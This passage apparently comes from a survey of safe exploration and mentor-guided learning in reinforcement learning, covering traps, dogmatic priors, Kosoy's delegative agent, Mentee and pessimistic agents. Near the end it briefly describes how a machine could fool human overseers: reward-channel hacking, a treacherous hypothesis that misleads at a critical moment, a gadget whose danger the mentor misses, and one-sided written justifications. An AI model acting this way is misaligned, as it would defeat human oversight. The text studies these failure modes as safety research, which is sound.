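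With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent is 99% sure that any deviation leads to hell. Suppose $\pi$ tells a robot to stay on its charging pad, where it earns 0.02 per step. The robot estimates that deviating is worth less than 0.01, so it stays, even if it could earn 1 per step by collecting cans in the next room. It would leave only if it came to expect 0.01 or less from staying.

Cohen and colleagues' theorem about asymptotically optimal agents relies on a similar lookalike environment, but with heaven in place of hell. An agent can find out whether an action leads to heaven or hell only by taking it, so an agent that must rule out every possible heaven has to try everything. An agent that is nearly certain of hell tries nothing new, so it never learns whether it was right.

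The dogmatic prior doesn't make the agent safe, because the policy could just as well tell the robot to drive towards the stairwell. The robot would then expect stopping to be worse. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, say that AIXI's prior determines whether it avoids traps or is steered into them. Leike and Hutter also construct an *indifference prior* for an agent with a fixed lifetime. Under this prior, the agent's actions don't affect what it expects to see during its life, so all policies look equally good and it has no reason to prefer the floor to the stairwell.

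### What remains of the claim that AIXI is optimal

These results undermine two senses in which AIXI was supposed to be optimal. One is *Legg–Hutter intelligence*, which averages an agent's value over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the test uses AIXI's own prior, but Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum if the test uses a different one. Conversely, under some priors, a policy of doing nothing scores almost as high as any policy can.

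The other sense is *Pareto optimality*, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI is Pareto optimal, but so is every other policy. If policies A and B differ, some computable environment leads both to the first situation where they disagree, then gives a reward of 1 forever for A's choice and 0 forever for B's. B does worse than A there, so B cannot do at least as well as A in every environment.

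Leike and Hutter call the dogmatic prior unnatural, but they have no good test for excluding such priors. A prior of this kind corresponds to a programming language in which some programs are unusually short. One possible test is to require that the language can imitate a standard one with little extra code. The dogmatic language would pass, because it needs only about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ extra bits, or 7 bits for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Imitating the dogmatic language in the standard one takes more code if the policy is complicated, but "stay on the pad" is a simple policy. Any such test also depends on which language counts as standard.

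The problem also occurs in less extreme forms, because any agent that avoids an action keeps its existing beliefs about that action, whether or not its fear is justified. Designers can correct an unfounded fear by making the agent explore more, but this brings back the danger of traps. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp, which explores enough to be weakly asymptotically optimal, has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

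There are exceptions. In ergodic MDPs, an agent that becomes ever more farsighted eventually learns to act optimally from any such prior, because it can try the actions it fears and recover if they go badly. At the other extreme, an agent that cares only about the next reward succeeds at sequence prediction, because it ignores everything after the next step, including any threat of hell.

### Choosing pessimism on purpose

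If the prior determines which actions an agent avoids, designers could try to choose one that makes it avoid the dangerous ones. Ebtekar and Cohen propose an agent whose prior allows rewards as low as $-L$, although its true rewards always lie between 0 and 1. Once the agent is used to high rewards, its prior implies that an unfamiliar action could increase them only slightly but could reduce them greatly.

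Suppose the agent expects 0.9 per step, and a new action would lead either to a reward of 1 forever or, with probability $p$, to $-L$ forever. The new action is worth $1 - p(1+L)$. If the worst possible reward is 0, the agent refuses only when $p$ is above 10%. With $L = 999$ it refuses when $p$ is above 0.01%. Since AIXI's prior never completely rules out that a simple, unprecedented event will be followed by disaster, a large enough $L$ makes the agent avoid being the first to cause any such event. (It hands control to a mentor when its expected value falls too low.)

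This fear of novelty is useful because it doesn't require a list of dangers. But the agent can't tell good novelty from bad, so it also avoids harmless new actions. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that this could prevent it from achieving things its mentors cannot. The agent, like AIXI, is impossible to compute exactly.

Another way to build in pessimism is to stop assigning probabilities to some dangers. *Infra-Bayesianism*, a framework that Kosoy and a co-author introduced in 2020, allows this. An infra-Bayesian agent can treat several hypotheses as possible without assigning them relative probabilities, and choose the policy with the best worst-case expected value. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small infra-Bayesian agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*.

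In the "trap bandit" experiment, the agent repeatedly chooses between two arms. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance on each pull of giving a reward of −1000, while in a safe world it doesn't. The infra-Bayesian agent knew that both kinds of world were possible but assigned no probability to either, whereas the Bayesian agents assigned probabilities that were sometimes badly wrong.

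| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Bayesian, assumes 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, assumes 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, assumes 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |

The second row shows that an agent that otherwise plans sensibly can do badly if its prior is wrong. Thompson sampling with the same wrong prior did about as badly, with a catastrophe in 64.5% of runs. The infra-Bayesian agent matched the well-informed Bayesian agent in mostly risky worlds, but in mostly safe worlds its median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's. The better arm's average reward is 0.4 higher per pull, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 pulls of the worse arm.

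The experiment shows the downside of pessimism more clearly than how to handle traps. The large penalty stands in for a catastrophe, but the agent can carry on afterwards and choose the other arm. Aryal and colleagues have so far implemented only problems in which the state doesn't change, and they leave planning over several steps to future work.

### Which dangers an agent can learn about safely

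Kosoy asks which priors allow an agent to learn its environment when some environments contain traps. A prior is *learnable* if some algorithm's expected regret, averaged over the prior and scaled so that a reward of 1 on every step counts as 1, goes to zero as the discount factor approaches 1. Priors that include environments with traps are generally not learnable. They still have a Bayes-optimal agent, since some policy always has the highest expected value, but that agent may do much worse than one that knew the environment from the start.

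The robot with the locked door illustrates both cases. If it knew what was behind the door, it would earn $0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.65$ on average. Without the window, the best it can do is stay for 0.5, so its regret remains 0.15 however close the discount factor is to 1. With the window, the ten steps without reward matter less as the discount factor approaches 1, and the regret goes to zero. The prior with the window is learnable even though it contains a trap, because the robot can safely find out about the danger before doing anything irreversible.

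In other cases the robot can only collect clues. *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) gives the example of a game with a deck of three cards, in which either card 1 or card 2 appears twice. The player has one chance to guess which. Before guessing, they can draw a card as often as they like, and the deck stays the same. Suppose the player initially thinks there is a 75% chance that card 2 is the duplicate. Each card 2 drawn doubles the odds in its favour, and each card 1 halves them. Drawing one card 2 raises the probability to 6/7, and drawing nine more card 2s than card 1s raises it above 99.9%.

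The player can never be certain, because an unlucky run of draws is always possible. But they can make the chance of a wrong guess as small as they want by drawing long enough. If the rules could force them to guess after any draw, they would lose this guarantee.

### Why the best plan is hard to find

Even with a good prior, computing the Bayes-optimal plan can be infeasible. Kosoy explains that with traps, the problem is NP-hard in the number of states and hypotheses. No algorithm can therefore solve every instance in time polynomial in those numbers unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely.

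Planning is hard partly because the agent could come to hold so many different beliefs. If every hypothesis is deterministic, each observation either rules a hypothesis out or leaves it in. Twenty hypotheses can leave more than a million different sets of remaining hypotheses, and the best action may differ for each. Without traps, the agent can often ignore these differences and test its hypotheses in almost any order, since it can recover from mistakes. Thompson sampling does this in polynomial time and comes close to Bayes-optimality in the long run. The order matters when there are traps, because one experiment may make it safe to try another, or may prevent the agent from ever trying anything else.

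The problem remains hard even if all hypotheses are deterministic and the agent accepts an approximate answer. However, the known result rules out only approximations with an error below roughly one divided by the number of hypotheses. This threshold shrinks as the number of hypotheses grows, so the result does not rule out useful approximations.

Bordais and Raskin describe more exactly how the difficulty depends on the number of hypotheses. They consider an agent in one of finitely many MDPs that share states and actions. The agent sees the state but not which MDP it is in, and it has a long-run goal, such as reaching a target or never entering a trap. Deciding whether some strategy achieves the goal with probability 1, or with probability arbitrarily close to 1, is *PSPACE-complete*. These problems can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, but computer scientists generally expect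 them to take exponential time.

If the number of possible environments is fixed, though, the same question can be answered in polynomial time. A designer who is worried about three ways a building might be dangerous can check whether a robot has a safe strategy, even if the building has many rooms. The answer doesn't depend on how likely the three possibilities are, as long as none has a probability of zero, because a strategy that succeeds with probability 1 on average must succeed with probability 1 in each environment.

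When no plan is certain to succeed, Bordais and Raskin's algorithm can approximate the best probability of success as closely as desired. It uses a polynomial amount of memory if the input probabilities are written in a lengthy format, and may need exponentially more otherwise. This is still better than in the general problem of planning with hidden information, where most such questions have no algorithm. These results help only when the designers' list of possible environments includes the true one.

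### Widening the set of safe actions

Checking whether a prior is learnable is itself NP-hard. Kosoy therefore suggests looking for special kinds of learnable prior that are easy to recognise, and proposes one called the *expanding safety envelope*. Each hypothesis comes with a list of actions that would be safe in each state if that hypothesis were true. An action is safe if it causes no permanent loss, even if it wastes some time. For every state, the list must also include an action that is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1. The agent then proceeds as follows:

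1. It finds the actions that are safe under every hypothesis it still considers possible, and chooses among them at random. If a state has no such action, the method fails.
2. It continues until it has settled into a set of states that it keeps returning to, and learns what the safe actions do there.
3. It discards the hypotheses that conflict with what it has learned.
4. With fewer hypotheses left, more actions may be safe under all of them. The agent adds these to its choices and starts again.

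The process ends when the agent knows enough safe actions to act optimally, or when it can't find any more.

In the locked-door example, staying in the room and looking through the window are safe whether the door leads to heaven or hell. Going through the door is safe only if it leads to heaven, so at first the robot doesn't consider it. It chooses at random between the other two actions and eventually looks through the window. If it sees heaven, it discards the hell hypothesis, and going through the door becomes safe. Without a window, the set of safe actions never grows and the robot stays where it is.

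Designers can check in polynomial time whether this procedure will work. Under any one hypothesis, the sets of states in which the agent might settle don't overlap, so there are at most as many sets as states. The check therefore doesn't have to go through every possible order of experiments, which is what makes Bayes-optimal planning hard.

This suggests a different rule from the optimism of UCRL2, which acts as if the best possibility consistent with its data were true. An agent should be optimistic where it can resolve its uncertainty while losing little reward, and pessimistic where finding out could lose a lot. It can assume that an unfamiliar corridor is a shortcut if it can turn back, but should assume that an unfamiliar stairwell is a trap. Kosoy doesn't expect this rule to produce exactly Bayes-optimal behaviour, but suggests it may be a good enough approximation.

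The rule could also help where every mistake is reversible. The standard regret bounds depend on the worst mistake an agent could make, such as running flat when a rescuer takes 1,000 steps to come. Kosoy calls such mistakes "quasi-traps" and expects an agent that treated them with the same caution to have much better guarantees.

The main weakness of the safety envelope is that someone has to supply correct lists of safe actions. In another sketch, Kosoy describes an agent that could look for such lists itself. The agent can calculate what its prior predicts after any sequence of actions, so it can use the prior as a simulator. It searches the simulation for a simple rule that avoids permanent loss, and applies the rule in the real world if it finds one. Falling into a simulated trap does no harm, but the agent can discover only the traps that its prior includes.

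### The Unique Games Conjecture

The safety envelope can also be too cautious. Suppose the robot's prior gives a 0.1% probability to a hypothesis under which approaching the window is fatal. Looking through the window is then no longer safe under every hypothesis, so the robot never learns what is behind the door. If the designers delete that hypothesis, the robot can learn again, but with a 0.1% chance that approaching the window is fatal. Ideally they would keep the most probable set of hypotheses for which the method still works, but Kosoy left open whether an efficient algorithm can find that set.

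Kosoy speculated that the answer might be connected to computer scientist Subhash Khot's *Unique Games Conjecture*. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, explains that the conjecture implies that, for a whole range of optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to find approximate solutions even slightly better than those given by a standard technique called semidefinite programming. Kosoy guessed that designers might likewise be unable to find the most probable set efficiently, but could find one that comes as close as any efficient algorithm can.

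In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture, including a version that a computer can check. The proof does not establish the link to traps, which would still require showing that the conjecture applies to the problem of choosing which hypotheses to keep.

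## Can a mentor guide a learner past traps?

An agent that cannot tell which actions lead to traps can ask a mentor who knows. Cohen and colleagues list several of the many rules researchers have devised for when an agent should ask for help. The agent might ask when its best and worst actions look almost equally good, when a very low reward looks likely, or when nothing it has seen resembles its current situation. Kosoy proved, apparently for the first time, that an agent that asks for help can have sublinear regret in an environment with traps and no resets. Kosoy calls this setting *delegative reinforcement learning*.

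### A mentor who is merely sane

On each step, the agent either chooses an action itself or lets a mentor (Kosoy says "advisor") choose one. The mentor's action affects the environment just as if the agent had taken it, and the agent sees both the action and the resulting state.

The mentor need not be good at the task. Kosoy only requires it to be *ε-sane*, which means that in every state $s$:

- every action the mentor might take belongs to $A^0(s)$, the set of actions that avoid traps
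- with probability greater than $\varepsilon$, the mentor takes an action that is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1.

A mentor who always leaves a robot on its charging pad avoids traps, but if the robot could get more reward elsewhere, the mentor fails the second condition and the robot never sees anything better. Where no action does permanent harm, a mentor who picks among three actions at random is sane for any $\varepsilon$ below one third. An agent that always deferred to this mentor would get no more reward than it would by acting at random, so it also has to learn when to stop deferring.

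The agent starts with $N$ hypotheses and considers them equally likely. Each one describes both how the environment works and how the mentor would behave in it. The agent then proceeds as follows:

1. At the start of each interval of $T$ steps, it draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, and finds the best policy for that hypothesis.
2. Before taking the action this policy recommends, it checks all the hypotheses it still considers possible. If the mentor might take the action under every one of them, the agent takes it.
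3. Otherwise it hands the step to the mentor.
4. It updates its beliefs using the new state and, if the mentor acted, the mentor's choice.
5. It discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold $\eta$. If this removes the hypothesis it drew, it takes only actions that pass the check in step 2 until the interval ends, and delegates when there are none.

In the two mirror-image environments, where one action earns 1 per step and the other leads to a trap, the agent needs to delegate only once to learn which action is safe. Suppose the agent draws the hypothesis that $a$ is the good action. Under the other hypothesis, a sane mentor would never take $a$, so the agent delegates. The mentor takes $a$, which rules out the other hypothesis, and the agent's regret is zero.

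The Heaven or Hell problem takes longer. Suppose a sane mentor would open the door with probability 10% on each step if it led to heaven, and never if it led to hell. Whenever the agent draws the heaven hypothesis, it hands control to the mentor. If the mentor opens the door, the agent is in heaven; otherwise, the odds that the door leads to heaven fall by 10%. Starting from even odds, the agent's probability that the door leads to heaven drops below 1% after the mentor leaves it shut for 44 steps. With $\eta = 0.01$, the agent then gives up on the door and stays in the room. If the door does lead to heaven, the chance of 44 such steps in a row is about 1%.

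The mentor never has to explain which actions are dangerous, because the agent infers this from what the mentor does and doesn't do. The agent may also take an action it has never seen the mentor take, if all the remaining hypotheses agree that the mentor *might* take it. This makes the algorithm more permissive than Cohen and colleagues suggest when they describe Kosoy's agent as repeating only what it has seen the mentor do in the same state.

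### How much help the agent needs

Kosoy proves two bounds, which hold when the discount factor is close enough to 1. If we scale regret so that losing a reward of 1 on every step counts as 1, the agent's regret is at most

$$C \left( N^6 \ln N \left( \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon} + |A| \right) (\bar{t}+1) \right)^{1/4} (1-\gamma)^{1/4}.$$

Here $\bar{t}$ measures how damaging a recoverable mistake can be, and $C$ is an unspecified constant. With high probability, the number of delegations is of order $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$.

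If $\gamma = 1 - 10^{-8}$, the agent plans about 100 million steps ahead. Then $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ is 0.01 and $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$ is 100. If we ignore the other factors, the agent loses about 1% of the attainable reward and asks for help about once in a million steps.

But the other factors are large. The table includes them for a mentor with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, three actions, $\bar{t} = 10$ and the same $\gamma = 1 - 10^{-8}$. Both columns omit the unknown constant $C$.

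| Hypotheses | Bound on regret | Scale of delegations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 | 1,500 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 40,000 |
| 100 | 51 | 2,200,000 |

Regret can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative in the last two rows unless $C$ is small. The agent would have to plan about 50,000 times as far ahead to get the same guarantee with ten hypotheses as with two. These are upper bounds, and the agent may do much better in practice, but they don't show that the method is feasible for an agent with a rich model of the world.

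The proof that the agent eventually stops delegating is based on its uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. This uncertainty starts at $\ln N$ and cannot fall below zero. The agent delegates only when the hypotheses disagree about what the mentor might do, and every hypothesis it still considers has a probability of at least $\eta$. Seeing the mentor's choice therefore reduces the uncertainty, on average by an amount of order $\eta\varepsilon$, so the expected number of delegations is of order $\ln N / (\eta\varepsilon)$. The $\varepsilon$ is in the denominator because the agent learns more slowly from a mentor who rarely takes the best action.

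Without the threshold $\eta$, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion could make the agent ask for ever. But the threshold also adds risk, because the agent may discard the true hypothesis after an unlucky run of observations and then take an action that the mentor would never take. Kosoy shows that this happens with probability at most $\eta(N-1)$, which is 9% for ten hypotheses and a threshold of 0.01. The guarantee therefore limits the chance of entering a trap but doesn't remove it. A lower threshold reduces the risk but increases the number of questions. The designers have to set the threshold and the interval length in advance, for the discount factor they have in mind.

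### Asking for an experiment

*Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* replaces the mentor with a weaker kind of help. The learner proposes a policy, and an outside source provides a *roll-out*, which is a report of what would happen if someone followed that policy for a number of steps. The source doesn't recommend actions, so nobody has to know which actions are good or even safe.

For a large class of multichain MDPs, the paper gives an algorithm whose "active regret" grows like $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps, while the learner requests only about $\log T$ steps of roll-outs. Ignoring constants, that is a regret of 10,000 and about 18 steps of roll-outs over 100 million steps, compared with a regret of order one million and 100 delegations under Kosoy's bounds. In small grid worlds, the algorithm did better than UCRL2's predecessor UCRL and another standard optimistic method, R-Max,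 neither of which can request roll-outs.

This exchange is a good one where roll-outs are available, but a roll-out of a fatal policy has to happen somewhere. A simulator can provide one harmlessly if it includes the danger, and records of past accidents might also provide one. If the only way to find out is to send a second robot down the stairwell, that robot is lost instead of the learner.

### Mentee, an agent that leaves exploring to others

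Kosoy's agent needs a short list of hypotheses and a fully visible state. Cohen and colleagues wanted an agent that could cope with any computable environment, as an alternative to the asymptotically optimal agents that their theorem shows are doomed. Their agent, *Mentee*, never experiments on its own. On most steps it takes the action it expects to bring the most reward, as AIXI does, and on the rest it defers to a mentor.

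Mentee's rule for when to defer is almost the same as the one that Inq uses for deciding when to explore. It starts with a probability for every computable environment and for every policy the mentor might have. *Information gain* is the amount by which new observations change these probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new beliefs and the old. Let $G_{m,k}$ be the information that Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, to gain from $m$ steps under the mentor. At step $t$ it defers with probability

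$$p_t = \sum_{m \geq 1} \frac{1}{m(m+1)} \left( \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k < m,\; k \leq t} \min\big(1,\; c\,G_{m,k}/m\big) \right),$$

where $c$ is a constant that the designers choose. If Mentee expects one bit per step from the mentor and $c = 0.1$, it defers on about 10% of steps. The sum runs over every length $m$ because some lessons take many steps, like watching the mentor walk to a distant room. Including earlier estimates keeps the probability of deferring high enough for a lesson to run to its end now and then.

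Mentee learns less each time the mentor repeats an action. Suppose pulling a lever produces a reward with an unknown probability, and Mentee initially considers all values of that probability equally likely. Watching the mentor pull it once gives Mentee about 0.28 bits of information about the probability. After 100 pulls, half of them successful, one more gives about 0.007 bits.

Mentee has two guarantees, provided its effective horizon stays bounded. With probability 1, $p_t$ goes to zero, and

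$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\left( V^{\text{Mentee}}_t - V^{\text{mentor}}_t \right) \geq 0,$$

so in the long run Mentee does at least as well from where it stands as the mentor would. The first guarantee holds because Mentee's initial beliefs contain only a finite amount of uncertainty. If $p_t$ kept returning to 5%, say, Mentee would keep completing informative lessons and would eventually learn more than there is to know. The second follows because Mentee's predictions about the mentor's policy become accurate once there is nothing left to learn from it. If following the mentor paid better than its own plan, Mentee would know and would switch.

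This aim is more modest than Kosoy's, which compares the agent with the best possible policy rather than with the mentor. In exchange, Mentee's mentor never has to take an optimal action. The assumptions allow a mentor who always stays in the familiar room, and a Mentee that stays there too and never finds out about heaven.

Cohen and colleagues tested an approximation of Mentee in the same trap-filled grid as Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq. An agent that enters a trap receives a penalty of 30 on every later step, while dispensers at least five moves from the start give a reward of 1 with probability 3/4. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than each of the other three agents and more than its mentor. It deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps, give or take 2.5 percentage points.

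The mentor led Mentee to the dispensers without entering a trap, and Mentee could then return to them on purpose, which the mentor never did. This clearly shows that a poor but safe mentor can be useful. It is weaker evidence about what happens when the mentor is not guiding Mentee. Cohen and colleagues write that "at least its exploration is safe", but admit that Mentee could still destroy itself while exploiting if its beliefs about an action it has never seen are wrong.

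Mentee's beliefs about the mentor are independent of its beliefs about the environment. If the mentor walks around the same cell a hundred times, Mentee learns that the mentor avoids it, but does not infer that the cell is dangerous. Kosoy's agent would infer this, because each of its hypotheses links the mentor's behaviour to the environment. All the agents in the grid also started out with a 25% probability that each cell was a trap. The penalty for being in a trap was 30 per step, so an unknown cell had an expected penalty of 7.5 per step, ten times what a dispenser yields. This prior kept Mentee away from unknown cells when it was not deferring to the mentor. An agent that didn't already suspect that traps existed would not have had this protection.

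### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, deal with the steps on which the agent acts for itself. Their agent also has a mentor and also considers a huge range of environments. When it acts alone, it ranks the environments by probability and takes them from the top until they cover more than a fraction $\beta$ of its beliefs. It then follows the policy with the best worst-case value among them:

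$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V^\pi_\nu.$$

With $\beta = 0.95$, the agent ignores only the least likely environments, which together have a probability of less than 5%.

This agent would rarely try anything on its own, so it relies on the mentor to explore. At each step, it randomly draws one environment and one possible mentor policy from its beliefs, and calculates how well that policy would do in that environment. It defers to the mentor if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, which might be uniform between 0 and 2. With that margin, if the sampled policy would achieve 0.9 and the agent's worst case is 0.5, it defers with probability 20%. If its own worst case is 0, it always defers, whatever the margin. Like Mentee, the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring goes to zero.

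The safety result concerns events that have never happened before. Let $E$ be any event that a sufficiently fast program could recognise, such as the robot pouring water over a rack of computers. The probability that the agent is ever the one to cause $E$ for the first time is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true environment $\mu$. To define $c_E$, imagine a lookalike of the true environment that behaves identically until $E$ happens and then gives a reward of 0 for ever. The constant $c_E$ is the lookalike's prior probability divided by that of the true environment.

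Until $E$ happens, the two environments predict the same observations, so no evidence can change their relative probability. If $\beta$ is high enough, the lookalike stays among the environments the agent considers. Causing $E$ is then worth 0 in the worst case, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor. This is the same imaginary hell that traps AIXI in an arbitrary policy under a dogmatic prior, but here the designers use it to preserve the status quo.

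The designers don't need to think of the rack of computers, or to know that water harms it. They only need a mentor who won't pour water over it. This is an advantage over methods that need a list of dangers, and the approach also covers catastrophes that nobody would notice until later. But the agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. If $w(\mu)$ and $c_E$ are both 0.01, keeping the risk below 1% takes a $\beta$ of 0.999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest that a long period of mentoring beforehand would help, because the agent would assign the true environment a much higher probability by the time it started acting. The remaining factor, $c_E$, is smallest for the events that are hardest to describe if the prior favours simple programs, so a given $\beta$ protects least against the most complicated dangers.

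The agent also treats unprecedented events alike, whether they are good or bad, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to bring about a very good outcome. Once the mentor has caused an event, even by accident, the theorem no longer applies to that event, and the agent may cause it again.

The agent can still do better than the mentor by taking familiar actions in better proportions. Suppose the mentor flips a fair coin to choose heads or tails, and the reward is 1 for heads and ½ for tails. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, however pessimistic it is. But as $\beta$ approaches 1, the probability that it ever takes an action the mentor would never take goes to zero, if a fast enough program can recognise such actions.

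No computer can run the agent in its general form, and the performance guarantees don't limit how long the agent may take to meet them. Tractable versions exist only for very simple sets of environments.

### Avoiding a danger and recognising one

In all these methods the agent decides when to involve the mentor. In an older approach, a person watches the agent and can block an action just before the agent takes it. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues wrote that having a person ready to intervene was then the only way to prevent all catastrophes for agents that learn without a model of their environment. Because learning takes millions of steps, they considered constant supervision too expensive, so they trained a second program on the person's decisions so that it could take over the blocking. They tried this on Atari games.

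Blocking leaves the agent free to do everything else, including things the person would never think of. Cohen and colleagues consider it a better solution than Mentee if we can trust the person to recognise dangerous actions as they arise, but they doubt that we can in complex environments. A disastrous sequence of actions may be so long and peculiar that a person would be very unlikely to carry it out, yet the same person may be unable to see what is wrong with it when a machine proposes it.

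A good electrician asked to wire a house will almost certainly not start a fire, but if asked to approve 400 unfamiliar instructions from a machine, may miss the one that would. Blocking relies on the mentor's ability to recognize dangerous actions, while Kosoy's agent, Mentee and the pessimist rely on the mentor's ability to act safely. Relying on the mentor to act safely seems the better protection against unfamiliar plans, although it means giving up the plans that only a machine would find.

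But an agent can mix the two. Rohin Shah raised such a case with Kosoy in a discussion under the Alignment Newsletter. In his example, a paperclip-maximising machine builds a complicated gadget, and the mentor doesn't realise it is a self-replicating robot that will turn everything into paperclips. Each step of the construction may look like something the mentor could have done.

Kosoy's answer was to have the mentor keep a diary within the environment, writing down the reasoning behind any complicated plan before acting on it. The mentor would then never build a gadget without explaining it, and neither would a machine that may only do what the mentor might do. The machine would first have to write an explanation that the mentor could have written. Kosoy added that this isn't enough, because the machine could write down every argument for a plan and leave out the arguments against it. As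 a remedy, Kosoy proposed having systems argue opposite sides, and described this as a direction for research.

### Where a sane mentor would come from

In the same newsletter, Shah commented that neither of Kosoy's two conditions is realistic for a human mentor, and described the plan as starting from strong assumptions and then weakening them. Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, had already said the same about an earlier version of the theory. That version relaxed a previous requirement that the mentor choose the optimal action more often than any other.

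Even a small chance of a fatal mistake adds up over many requests. If a mentor makes a fatal mistake once in 10,000 actions and the agent asks 1,500 times, the chance of at least one is about 14%. Without the agent, the same mentor would have to act 100 million times and would almost certainly make a fatal mistake, so delegation still greatly reduces the risk.

A more serious problem is that the agent's check rules out an action only if the mentor has exactly zero probability of taking it. If the agent's hypotheses accurately give the mentor a one-in-a-billion chance of taking any given action in any state, every action passes the check and the agent never asks the mentor. If they instead describe a perfect mentor, the agent will discard the true hypothesis the first time it sees the mentor make a mistake. In the newsletter discussion, Kosoy proposed replacing the yes-or-no check with a limit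 on how far the agent's behaviour may differ from the mentor's. If the agent takes each action at most ten times as often as the mentor does, it will also make each kind of fatal mistake at most ten times as often.

Nearly sane mentors exist for established trades. Cohen and colleagues suggest a pilot for flying, a surgeon for surgery, or an automated system that people already trust. They also compare mentoring to raising children. Parents arrange a child's surroundings so that most mistakes are recoverable ("Breaking an arm is fine; breaking a neck is not"), until the child can judge which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate. Parents have usually survived the dangers they protect their children from. The methods need mentors with similar experience, but nobody has that experience with an entirely new kind of machine.

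Even an experienced mentor may be safe only when working alone. A pilot who takes over midway through an autopilot's manoeuvre may not know which action is safe next. Kosoy's definition requires the mentor to be sane in every state, including those that only the agent would bring about.

### Dangers the mentor cannot stop

A sane mentor never loses anything permanently, which in some situations requires brilliance as well as care. Suppose a building has a gas leak that may cause an explosion at any moment. Each minute's delay adds to the probability of permanent loss, so a mentor who hesitates is not sane. Kosoy conceded that this made the theory unsuitable for studying how an AI could prevent a catastrophe, because it assumed a mentor who could already prevent any catastrophe without help.

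A follow-up by Kosoy relaxes this. It divides states into safe ones, dangerous ones where a catastrophe is impending, and corrupt ones where rewards are unreliable. The mentor must be sane in safe states. In dangerous states, it may let a catastrophe happen with a small probability $\delta$ on each step, as long as it sometimes takes the right action.

Kosoy's example works like a combination lock. Only the correct code of $n$ binary digits ends the danger, every key press carries a risk $\delta$ of catastrophe, and confirming a wrong code is fatal. The mentor presses keys at random, but confirms the correct code with probability $\varepsilon$ when it appears. When the code is wrong, the mentor almost always deletes a digit. Kosoy interprets the codes as plans, which the mentor can approve but not invent.

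With 40 digits and a risk of $1/40^5$ per key press, or about one in 100 million, the mentor alone would need roughly $2^{40}$ key presses, about a trillion, and is practically certain to encounter a catastrophe first. Somebody who knew the code would need about 41 key presses, at a total risk of roughly 4 in 10 million. The agent draws a code from a list of candidates, each tied to a hypothesis. It enters the digits itself, since the mentor might press any of those keys, then hands control to the mentor for the confirmation. The agent learns whether the candidate was right by seeing whether the mentor confirms or deletes.

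This answers the objection in principle, because the agent succeeds where its mentor would almost certainly fail. But the guarantee is weak, because the bound on the agent's probability of catastrophe shrinks only like $n^{-1/4}$. That factor is 0.4 at 40 digits and 0.1 at 10,000, and it must be multiplied by an unknown constant. The mentor must also be able to tell a good plan from a bad one, which Cohen and colleagues doubted people can do.

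### Is ignorance the right thing to worry about?

Mentors protect an agent from traps it would enter out of ignorance, but Shah worried more about deliberate harm. Kosoy replied that most deliberate harm is also a kind of ignorance, and gave two examples, one of which was an agent that hacks its own reward channel.

In the other example, an agent with a very broad prior may include a hypothesis that contains something like an agent with aims of its own. The hypothesis predicts everything correctly for years, so the agent comes to rely on it. At a critical moment, it makes false predictions that lead the agent to take a catastrophic action. Kosoy argues that delegation would prevent this. At the critical moment, this hypothesis and the accurate ones give different predictions of what the mentor might do, so the agent defers to the mentor. The mentor's action then provides evidence against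 the false hypothesis before anything irreversible has happened.

This is the most persuasive reason to think that mentoring could help against more than accidents. The argument holds only if an honest hypothesis still has a probability above the threshold by then, and if the treacherous one can't also predict the mentor correctly while misrepresenting what follows. Mentoring also doesn't help when the designers have specified the wrong reward, as with Shah's paperclip machine, which understands the world accurately. Delegative reinforcement learning takes the rewards as given, whereas *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of the wider research programme, proposes a different protocol meant to learn what the user values.

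Shah also asked whether delegation provides any safety that a person couldn't provide by reviewing every action, or whether it just takes less human effort. Kosoy replied that the current version more or less just saves effort, with a conservative reviewer. That is still useful if an agent needs a few thousand reviews instead of 100 million. But the saving depends on the agent knowing when to ask, and it asks only when its hypotheses conflict. If the true environment isn't among them, they may all favor the same fatal action, and the agent would take it without asking. Plaut starts from this problem and proposes that agents first learn to recognize unfamiliar situations, and then ask for help or fall back on something safe.

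## How can a learner stay safe in situations it has never seen?

Plaut and several co-authors describe an agent that acts alone when its situation resembles one that a mentor has already dealt with, and asks for help otherwise. A later version, which has no mentor, does nothing when a situation looks too unfamiliar.

### Why a list of states is not enough

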